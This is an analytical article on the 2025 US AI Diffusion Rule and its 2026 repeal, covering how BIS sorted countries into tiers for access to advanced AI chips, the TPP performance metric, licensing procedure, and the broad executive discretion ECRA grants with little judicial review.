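# The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and executive discretion over tiered access to AI chips

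## The chips, the licenses and the agency that issues them

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that sorted the world's countries into three groups, each with different access to the chips used to train and run AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on January 15, 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. In May 2025, under Donald Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, during which access depended on negotiated deals and on changes in how BIS treated license applications. BIS then deleted most of it in a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also created a license requirement for advanced chips going to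 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

BIS acts under powers that Congress delegated in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The rules it issues are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### Why large numbers of chips matter

An AI model turns an input into an output through many mathematical operations, mostly multiplications of large grids of numbers. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training means running huge quantities of data through the model and correcting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Many of the multiplications can run at the same time, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used for computer graphics and gaming. One GPU can't handle a leading model, so developers connect large numbers of them in clusters. Running the finished model requires the same kind of chip, and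 more of them as more people use it.

Chips are not improving fast enough to meet the growing computing demand of large AI models. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 data center GPUs from Nvidia, the dominant US designer, and found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.43 years. By the estimates it cites, the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. To keep pace over three years without lengthening its training runs, a developer therefore needs roughly three to fifteen times as many chips.

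BIS based the 2025 rule on advanced models' dependence on chips. If only large clusters can train the most advanced models, a government that decides where the clusters go can influence who trains them. Chips are also easier to track than models, because a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere at once, while servers have to cross a border and then sit in a building with a large power supply. But the dependence is not absolute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, a weakened Nvidia chip, and made up part of the difference through better programming.

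Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap, and AMD's best chip of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that margin too small to threaten Nvidia's position, which also depends a good deal on its software. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, had production capacity equal to 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a forecast that this share will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Two countries control about 90 percent of the world's computing power for developing and running frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity*.

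US law can apply to a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, software or tools, if they are of a listed kind and bound for a listed destination. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the list of destinations to the whole world, and BIS kept that extension when it repealed most of the rest of the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

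### Measuring chips: total processing performance

Each entry on the EAR's control list describes a kind of product. Entry 3A090.a covers chips above certain performance limits, and entry 4A090.a covers computers that contain such a chip. The term "advanced AI chip" refers to both.

The limits use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × bit length

MAC TOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step is a multiplication plus an addition. Doubling MAC TOPS gives the trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS) that chipmakers list on their data sheets, so in practice TPP is TFLOPS times the number of bits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

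Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits. That figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros, which Nvidia says doubles the standard rate. TPP excludes sparsity, which leaves about 989 TFLOPS and gives the H100 a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast but each operation counts for half as much.

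A chip falls under 3A090.a in either of two cases:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first limit. The density limit covers smaller chips that a buyer could otherwise buy in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less.

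TPP also adds up across chips, which makes it usable for shipments, data centers and whole countries. The regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026 require license applicants to total the TPP of every chip they want to send. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for data centers that serve Chinese companies, among others, and dividing by 15,800 turns that into about 760 "H100-equivalents". (In that rule BIS writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following Executive Order 14434. The term does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

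The conversion is rough because TPP doesn't measure memory, which matters a great deal for AI. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, yet it counts as exactly one H100.

### How a license decision works

Suppose that at the end of 2023 a US company wanted to ship H100 servers to a data center in Riyadh. It would first find the servers' entry on the control list, 4A090.a, and then check the destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered Country Groups, and Saudi Arabia is in D:4, one of the groups to which the chip controls then applied. The company would therefore need a license from BIS to ship the servers.

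The company would also have to check the end user, who will own or use the servers, because sales to some buyers require a license wherever the buyer is. Then it would look for a license exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual license if the shipment meets stated conditions. If no exception fits, the company applies for a license. BIS works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State on these controls, and it judges each application under a published license review policy. That policy can be a presumption of approval, under which the applicant can expect a license unless something is wrong, a presumption of denial, which is the reverse, or case-by-case review, which presumes neither outcome.

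License applications to ship chips to a Saudi-owned data center in Riyadh carried a presumption of approval. That presumption would not have applied to the same data center if its owner's parent company were headquartered in Beijing. Applications to ship chips to Shenzhen carried a presumption of denial. A German-owned data center in Frankfurt needed no license.

BIS can change a country's access at any of these steps, even without changing the license requirement. In January 2026 it loosened its China policy through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review but left the license requirement unchanged.

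The controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology: exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a country. BIS did not treat renting out computing power over the internet as any of these, a position it took in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in a third country, until the November 2026 rule limited the practice.

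### Country tiers before 2025

Access to chips already differed by country before the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the first chip controls on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a license to send advanced chips to China and took effect in stages that month. The controls covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, close copies of its A100 and H100 with slower links.

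The 2022 document was an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency considers public comments on it. BIS used the same form in 2023, January 2025 and November 2026. Companies complained about the lack of warning, and BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

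That second rule, published on October 25, 2023, added the density limit and dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also changed the license requirement to cover three Country Groups: D:1 (countries of national security concern), D:4 (missile technology concern) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Macau was listed separately alongside D:5. Countries that were also in groups A:5 or A:6, the lists of closer partners, stayed exempt.

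BIS set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau and a presumption of approval for the other countries on the list. So by the end of 2023, some countries could receive chips without a license, some needed a license that BIS expected to grant, and some needed one that it expected to refuse. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle group more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule introduced tiers.

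The same rule applied the control to companies as well as territory. Any firm with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters in D:5 or Macau needed a license for advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. This kept firms from avoiding the control by buying through foreign subsidiaries. The requirement outlived the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026 that it had never lapsed, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* reports. O'Melveny, another law firm, had advised clients after the May 2025 announcement that the 2022 and 2023 restrictions remained in place.

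In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers. An operator in a country with a license requirement, other than those in Country Group D:5, could now be approved once and then receive advanced AI chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator had to accept security conditions, so access depended partly on a company's conduct as well as its location.

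BIS described its earlier controls as aimed at keeping even small numbers of chips from military and intelligence services in countries of concern. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended controls to large quantities of chips going to the rest of the world. It created a worldwide license requirement, with exceptions for the United States and 18 partners, and limited the total computing power that most other countries could obtain.

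### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- **January 13, 2025:** The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from May 15 for most provisions.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the rule in the Federal Register.
- **May 13, 2025:** The Trump administration announces that it will rescind the rule and that BIS will not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.
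- **May 15, 2025:** The rule's main compliance date passes.
- **May 2025:** Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly negotiate agreements to buy US chips, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*.
- **December 2025:** The US government agrees to exports of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in return for a 25 percent fee, as Del Sozzo and colleagues record.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS publishes its change to case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.
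- **May 31, 2026:** BIS issues guidance that the 2023 headquarters-based license requirement remains in force.
- **November 15, 2026:** BIS announces the rule on remote access in a press release.
- **November 16, 2026:** BIS files the rule for public inspection.
- **November 19, 2026:** The rule takes effect, repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, restores the license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds one for five more countries.

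## The legal powers used to set country tiers without new legislation

BIS created the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the list of five countries it added in November 2026, without new legislation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated its power over exports to the executive branch through broad statutes (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The statute that covers chips is ECRA. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents used emergency powers to keep the export regulations in force (Moloney, 2025, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*).

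### What ECRA delegates

The basic grant of power is short. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, section 4812 of Title 50, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners ship them. Section 4813 then assigns sixteen tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. None of the sixteen is to rank countries. BIS assembles a tier system out of more general powers:

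1. It puts a product on the control list (paragraph 1).
2. It requires a license to ship that product to certain destinations, and it can attach conditions to a license or later suspend or revoke it (paragraph 5).
3. It creates exceptions for the destinations or buyers it trusts (paragraph 14).
4. It announces how it will treat applications from everyone else, under the licensing procedure in section 4815.

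Paragraph 15 also allows BIS to notify an individual company that it needs a license. Paragraph 16 lets the Secretary take any other action "necessary to carry out" the statute, unless another law prohibits it.

Section 4819 of the U.S. Code sets the penalties. A willful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlicensed shipment of servers worth $100 million could cost the exporter $200 million. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting controlled items. These penalties apply to breaches of a regulation, an order or a license, so violating a condition in one company's license carries the same penalties as violating a published rule.

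ECRA does not require the executive branch to notify or report to Congress before moving a country from one chip tier to another. Congress has imposed such requirements elsewhere. If the Secretary of State has found that a government repeatedly supports international terrorism, Commerce must notify three congressional committees at least 30 days before it issues certain licenses for that country. The President must also report to Congress before the finding can be lifted, in some cases 45 days ahead.

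The departments that ECRA names do not necessarily make the decisions. In its press release of November 15, 2026, BIS said the rule on remote access was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and security staff. Section 4813 names neither, although it allows consultation with other agencies "as appropriate". A government that wants better access to chips may therefore need to persuade people outside the agency that signs the rule.

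### How loosely the stated aims bind a choice of countries

ECRA includes a statement of policy, section 4811 of the U.S. Code. Some of its aims favor restricting exports to keep other countries from acquiring items that would add significantly to their military potential, to the detriment of US security, and to preserve American military superiority. Under its other aims, the government should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, keep American companies competitive abroad, coordinate with other countries, and limit unilateral controls to protecting "specific" security and foreign policy interests.

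The last paragraph is the strictest, allowing the government to use its powers under the statute only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Taken literally, that would rule out many uses of those powers, because the objectives conflict. Refusing a sale to a Malaysian data center may lower the risk of diversion, but an American company also loses a customer. In practice, officials balance the objectives against each other, and they can describe almost any choice of countries as a balance.

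The history of the AI Diffusion Rule shows that ECRA's aims do little to determine policy. BIS relied on the statute's concern for American technological leadership when it designed the tiers in January 2025. Four months later Commerce declined to enforce them, saying it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. BIS also set its own standards for sorting countries. Under the January rule, officials were to weigh a destination's "sensitivity", the amount of computing power and the recipient's security commitments. In November 2026 BIS singled out five countries for an "unacceptable risk of diversion", though Section 4811 contains no test for that phrase or for "sensitivity".

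### Which procedures ECRA removes

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. ECRA switches most of it off. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, section 4821 of Title 50, functions exercised under ECRA are not subject to sections 551, 553 through 559, or 701 through 706 of Title 5. Those numbers stand for three important protections:

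- Section 553 would normally make an agency propose a rule, take public comments and then wait 30 days before the final version takes effect.
- Sections 554 to 558 govern formal hearings and the handling of licenses, including notice before an agency takes a license away.
- Sections 701 to 706 let people who are harmed by an agency's action sue, and let a court strike the action down as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence.

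The two exceptions concern penalties. BIS can impose a civil penalty only after an opportunity for a hearing on the record, and a parallel provision covers penalties under the anti-boycott rules. An exporter accused of breaking the rules therefore has more procedural protection than one that loses an entire country's market because BIS changed the rules.

The exclusion does not cover section 552, which contains the Freedom of Information Act and the duty to publish rules of general application. It also leaves in place the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, applied that requirement even to the May 2025 non-enforcement policy in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Section 4821 also requires the President to give one Senate and one House committee advance notice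 of proposed changes to the EAR and explain the reasons. It gives the committees no vote and sets no minimum waiting period.

BIS still chooses to invite comments, usually after it has decided on a rule. For the November 2026 rule, it opened a 60-day comment period on the day the rule took effect.

The 1979 act already had the same exclusion, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, and the National Academies noted that the act was the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department from judicial review under the APA. Congress had paired that exclusion with a statement of its intent on public participation, but section 4821, enacted in 2018, has no such statement.

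### What a company or a government could still claim

A company that loses access to chips can still sue, arguing that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or outside the powers Congress gave it. The leading case involved Changji Esquel Textile, a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In 2020 BIS put the mill on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that generally cannot receive US exports, on the ground that it used forced labor. The company denied this and argued that ECRA authorizes the list for threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programs, not for human rights abuses.

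In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the company's claim was unlikely to succeed. The court has compared this type of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football. The company had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". The court found no such prohibition. It reasoned that ECRA's general aims include protecting human rights, so listing abusers helps carry out the statute, and paragraph 16 allows whatever is necessary for that. The company cited standard rules of interpretation, such as the rule that a specific power limits a general one. Katsas replied that these rules can settle close questions but cannot create a clear prohibition where Congress wrote none. He added that courts owe the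 executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

The decision affects country tiers in two ways. First, the court treated ECRA's broad aims as a source of power for BIS, while the company had hoped to use the statute's narrower purposes to limit that power. Second, the court doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim over a breach of BIS's own regulations. If that view holds, a rejected applicant probably cannot enforce a published presumption of approval.

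Eleven days earlier, in a case brought by FedEx, the same court had confirmed that the demanding standard applies even though ECRA withdraws only review under the APA and does not bar every lawsuit. The court's August 2026 decision on DJI, the Chinese drone manufacturer, shows the difference that APA-style review makes. DJI challenged the Defense Department's decision to label it a Chinese military company under a different statute. It argued that the label violated its due process rights, lacked evidence and was inadequately explained (Garcia, 2026). The court reversed part of the ruling against DJI and sent the case back. Under ECRA, a chip exporter cannot argue lack of evidence or inadequate explanation unless the failure is so extreme that it amounts to acting without power.

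The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney thinks it could threaten BIS's use of "national security", but she still expects courts to uphold expansive findings. *Loper Bright* is also harder to apply here because it rested on section 706 of the APA, one of the sections that ECRA excludes.

*Out of Control* (Teter 2026) makes the fullest recent argument that BIS has gone too far. Teter objects to the foreign direct product rule for companies on the Entity List, which can apply to a French robot vacuum cleaner if a chip inside it came from a factory that uses certain US technology. Courts try to read an ambiguous statute so that it does not conflict with international law, which lets a state regulate conduct abroad to protect its security. Teter therefore concludes that ECRA authorizes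 such controls only on genuine security grounds. The argument is weaker against the chip tiers because they cover a defined class of products with military uses, and Teter accepts that controls confined to security-relevant products are defensible. It would be stronger if the US government openly traded a country's chip access for an economic concession.

A company challenging its country's tier would probably start with the final paragraph of section 4811, because "only in furtherance of all" is at least mandatory language. But the phrase is not specific, so a judge would have to decide whether restricting Malaysia serves ten competing aims at once, and the D.C. Circuit has said it defers on such judgments. The company could also bring constitutional claims, such as the due process claim that Changji Esquel made and the appeals court did not have to decide. It could argue that Congress delegated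 its power without a meaningful standard, though Teter thinks this claim is unlikely to succeed either.

Foreign governments have even fewer legal options. As Teter explains, the United States no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so it would have to consent to a case. The World Trade Organization can hear a complaint without American consent, but its Appellate Body has no judges because Washington has blocked appointments, so the losing side can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. In US courts, sovereign immunity protects the government from suits by foreign states, and the statute that adopted the trade agreements bars challenges to federal agencies based on those agreements. A government in a low tier can negotiate or retaliate, but it has no realistic prospect of winning a judgment that would restore its access.

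### The instruments

With so few procedural duties, officials can choose among several ways to change a country's access. The table sets out the main ones.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | Published? | How fast it acts | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | BIS, after notice to two congressional committees | Yes, in the Federal Register | On publication, or on a later date that BIS chooses | A new rule, or a rule suspending it |
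| Change of license review policy | BIS, by amending the EAR | Yes | On the amendment's effective date, but goods move only after BIS grants licenses | A new amendment; under case-by-case review, BIS can also simply refuse more applications |
| License exception | BIS, by amending the EAR | Yes | On the effective date, for exporters who meet the conditions | An amendment that narrows or deletes it |
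| Guidance | BIS | Usually, on its website | Immediately | New guidance |
| "Is informed" letter to one company | BIS | Not necessarily; the company may disclose it | On receipt | A second letter |
| Condition on a single license | BIS, with the other licensing departments | Not normally | When BIS issues the license | BIS amends, suspends or revokes the license |
| Designation by the Secretary | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser | Necessary if it is to bind exporters generally | Once the consultation is complete | The Secretary withdraws it, or BIS amends the underlying rule |
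| Non-enforcement policy | Commerce Department | By press release in May 2025 | Immediately | Another announcement, since the rule is still law |

With almost every instrument, the executive can reverse a decision about as easily as it made it. A country that gains access through an amendment to the EAR can lose it through the next one, without a vote in Congress or a period for objections. BIS made the January 2026 change for China, for example, in a final rule a few pages long, and another short rule could restore the presumption of denial.

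BIS can also suspend a rule. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, an interim final rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the rule until November 9, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Suspensions and non-enforcement policies both leave the text available for later use, but a suspension has a firmer legal basis. It temporarily lifts the requirement, whereas exporters under a non-enforcement policy are still bound by it and rely on the government's promise not to enforce it.

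Competitors and foreign governments can read an interim final rule, but they may never learn what BIS wrote in a letter to one company or in the conditions of a license. Two countries in the same published tier can therefore have very different access to AI chips.

### Whether the discretion is justified

The best argument for broad discretion is that it lets BIS act quickly. Morrison Foerster records that the November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. That left little time for the stockpiling that ordinary rulemaking would allow. Chips also change faster than statutes, and Congress wanted a system that could adapt to new threats.

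Secret intelligence is another reason. BIS designed the January 2025 tiers with help from the intelligence agencies, and evidence that a particular data center passes chips to China may come from sources the government cannot reveal in open court. Moloney argues that BIS should keep its authority for reasons like this, since its experts are well placed to identify risky buyers. But she also wants officials to give listed companies factual reasons and cite the part of ECRA they rely on. BIS could do the same for countries by publishing the signs of diversion that move a country into a stricter tier, without disclosing how it learned about a given shipment.

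Discretion also gives the government something to bargain with. The Trump administration suspended the Affiliates Rule in a deal in which China agreed to halt its restrictions on rare earth exports. Teter treats this as evidence against the rule, because a government that believed a control was essential to security would not trade it away. Her argument goes a little too far, since foreign policy is one of ECRA's stated purposes and section 4812 requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation on export controls. Offering chips to a country that agrees to police diversion therefore fits the statute well. Her objection is more convincing when the concession has nothing to do with security, because each such trade makes it harder for other governments to believe the next security finding.

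Unpredictability is the main drawback. The clearest example so far came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced AI models to any foreign person. Paragraph 15 of section 4813 allows individual requirements of this kind. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A data center is harder to switch off, but its owner still needs replacement parts, upgrades and the next generation of hardware. Teter expects foreign buyers to allow for this risk when they decide whether to rely on American technology.

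Favoritism is harder to show, partly because the evidence would be in unpublished letters and license conditions. If BIS approves one Gulf company's application and leaves a similar one waiting, outsiders have little way to tell whether the reason was better security, a larger investment in the United States or a personal connection in the White House. Courts are not in a position to ask for the reasons either.

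Section 4811 of ECRA requires an export control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". In January 2025, BIS cited these words to explain why it gave companies until May 15 to comply, saying they needed time to read the rule and comment on it. Commerce dropped enforcement two days before that deadline.

Published rules are reasonably transparent because they include reasons and anyone can read them. Letters and individual conditions are much less transparent, and ECRA requires little more of them, since section 4815 provides transparency only to the applicant, about the status of an application and the reason for a denial. BIS's record on timeliness is mixed. It can impose a control within days, but it took eighteen months to remove from the regulations a rule it had already rejected in a press release.

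The system fails most clearly on predictability, and better administration would only partly fix this. Section 4811 lists predictability as an aim in the same sentence as flexibility to meet new threats. A rule that takes effect before smugglers can react also takes effect before lawful buyers can, and a threat to reduce a country's access is useful in a negotiation only if that access is insecure. BIS could do more for lawful buyers without giving up either advantage. In January 2025 it let shipments that were in transit when compliance began continue under the old terms, and in November 2026 it gave data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license. But such grace periods are optional. A company cannot sue because the system is unpredictable, since section 4811 states an aim and not the clear prohibition that *Changji Esquel* requires, and only Congress can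 turn that aim into a duty.

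## How the January 2025 rule sorted countries and capped their chips

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but relaxed the requirement for most buyers. How far BIS relaxed it depended on the destination, where the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered, and how much computing power was involved. Chips just below the 3A090.a limits stayed under the 2023 controls.

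BIS chose a worldwide license requirement with exceptions instead of the outright exemptions it had given friendly countries in 2023. It did so because exceptions can carry conditions and because the paperwork would show officials where the chips were and who was using them. Chinese companies had also bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier rules did not cover.

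Officials also wanted to stop negotiating access one deal at a time. G42, an Emirati technology company, had gained access to Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*). The rule turned terms like these into standard conditions that any company could read in advance.

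### The three groups of countries

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

BIS gave two criteria for choosing Tier 1 countries. The government had to have measures in place against the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would lead firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. An outsider can roughly check the first criterion against a country's export control laws and its record of enforcing them. The second is a forecast of how companies will behave. BIS published no assessment of any country under either criterion, and the rule does not explain why thirteen of NATO's 32 members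 were in Tier 1 while the other nineteen, including Poland, were not. The official criteria fit the list less well than Winter-Levy's description of the group as close intelligence partners, close NATO allies and countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan.

Buyers in Tier 1 could use a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It applied only if the buyer and its ultimate parent's headquarters were both in Tier 1 countries, so a data center in Paris with an owner in Abu Dhabi did not qualify. The buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to send the chips to a prohibited user or use, not to pass them to a company from outside Tier 1 without permission, and not to rent such a company enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. The exporter had to file the certificate with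 BIS if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The White House said no restrictions applied to chip sales to the 18 partners. This was nearly true for a French company buying for its own use, but not for foreign-owned firms in France or French cloud companies with customers outside Tier 1. A day after publishing the rule, BIS also limited the exception for some chips to products from "approved" or "authorized" designers, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). This condition was meant to protect chip factories from customers who misreport what they are having made.

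Tier 3 was Macau plus Country Group D:5, whose less obvious members include Cambodia, Lebanon, Nicaragua and the Democratic Republic of Congo. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these destinations and for companies headquartered there. It also kept a narrow exception for chips not designed for data centers. The exporter had to notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS now also asked whether the buyer planned to combine the chips into a cluster.

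Every other country was in Tier 2. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* puts the total at about 150 countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil. The license requirement was new for Switzerland and Malaysia. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept their presumption of approval from 2023, but it now ended once each country reached a set amount of computing power.

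### Small orders and the country allocation

The simplest route for a Tier 2 buyer was the license exception for Low Processing Performance (LPP), which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this level, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. Orders under the exception did not count against the country's cap (BIS press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

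BIS wrote several safeguards into the exception to stop buyers from assembling a large cluster out of small orders:

- The limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries.
- Purchases from all exporters counted toward the same total.
- The chips had to go directly to the buyer, without a distributor in between.
- The buyer had to certify that it was still below the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment.
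- The exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more (3.2 million TPP).

These checks relied heavily on what buyers said about themselves. A smuggler who set up ten companies with no visible common owner could have asked for 17,000 chips a year, and BIS would have had to discover the connection on its own.

Two other exceptions exempted whole categories of trade from the system. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception let private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such chips, which kept assembly plants in countries like Malaysia supplied. The companies could not use the chips to train AI models, and exporters had to account at least every six months for what had entered and left each facility. An older exception, which BIS extended to all of Tier 2, covered chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as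 powerful gaming cards.

A Tier 2 buyer without special status needed a license to get more than 1,700 H100s in a year. BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its allocation for 2025 through 2027, which was 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Every Tier 2 country, from India to Luxembourg, had the same allocation. Because BIS set it in TPP, a country that bought newer chips with twice the TPP of an H100 would reach it after about 25,000 chips.

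The allocation limited the installed base of chips in a country and didn't renew each year. Chips that failed or left the country stopped counting toward it, and chips that had arrived before 2025 never counted. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licenses generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. Both rules made it harder to reserve part of a country's cap without a real sale. BIS set no order of priority among applicants, so the companies that obtained licenses first would have used up the allocation.

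BIS did not say clearly how early shipments would count toward the caps. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote that exports would count from the effective date in January 2025, but under the regulation itself, it would count the chips it had licensed. A Malaysian company needed no license until May 15, so any chips it bought in the four months before then could have gone uncounted.

The rule was also unclear about data centers whose owner came from another tier, such as an American company building in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country. One paragraph of the regulation set a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in Tier 1 and did not mention a cap. The next paragraph applied the cap to any shipment to a Tier 2 country. Perkins Coie treats the cap as the policy for "all other exports", which suggests that the American company would have been exempt. But the BIS web page *Public Information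 for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that any amount approved under a license would count against the host country's allocation. If American companies' licenses counted toward the cap but were not limited by it, those companies could have used up Malaysia's allocation and left none for local firms.

A government could double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS would then add the country to a list in the regulations. The list was empty when the rule came out. BIS described the assurances only as a commitment to protect advanced chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The White House described a broader arrangement in which a government would align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The inclusion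 of clean energy, which has little to do with chip smuggling, suggests that officials already meant to use the allocation to bargain over other things.

### Approved companies

The largest quantities went through the validated end user program for pre-approved data centers. BIS split the approval into national and universal versions, and chips sent under either did not count against the host country's allocation.

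Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply for National status, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. Each approval came with a ceiling that rose every quarter until 2027. The ceiling at the start of 2025 was 633 million TPP, which equals 40,000 H100s at 15,825 TPP each, so BIS evidently counted in H100s. It rose to about 60,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2025, 100,000 by the end of the year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

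BIS chose these numbers to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The ceiling for the first quarter of 2026 was 120,000 H100-equivalents, so BIS apparently expected a leading training cluster to be about that size at the start of 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected one of about 320,000 at the start of 2026.

The ceiling applied to each company, and BIS set no limit on how many companies it could approve in one country. Three approved companies in the United Arab Emirates could together have held 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, about nineteen times the country's basic allocation of 50,000. The basic allocation therefore limited a country much less than it appears to, provided that BIS was willing to approve companies there.

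In exchange, a company had to accept nineteen paragraphs of conditions, many of them concerning China. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from makers in Tier 3 countries, which would rule out a data center built around Huawei hardware. It could have no ties, including joint research, to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that the EAR restrict, and it had to report all but very small Chinese ownership stakes. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military needed an escort to enter the data center.

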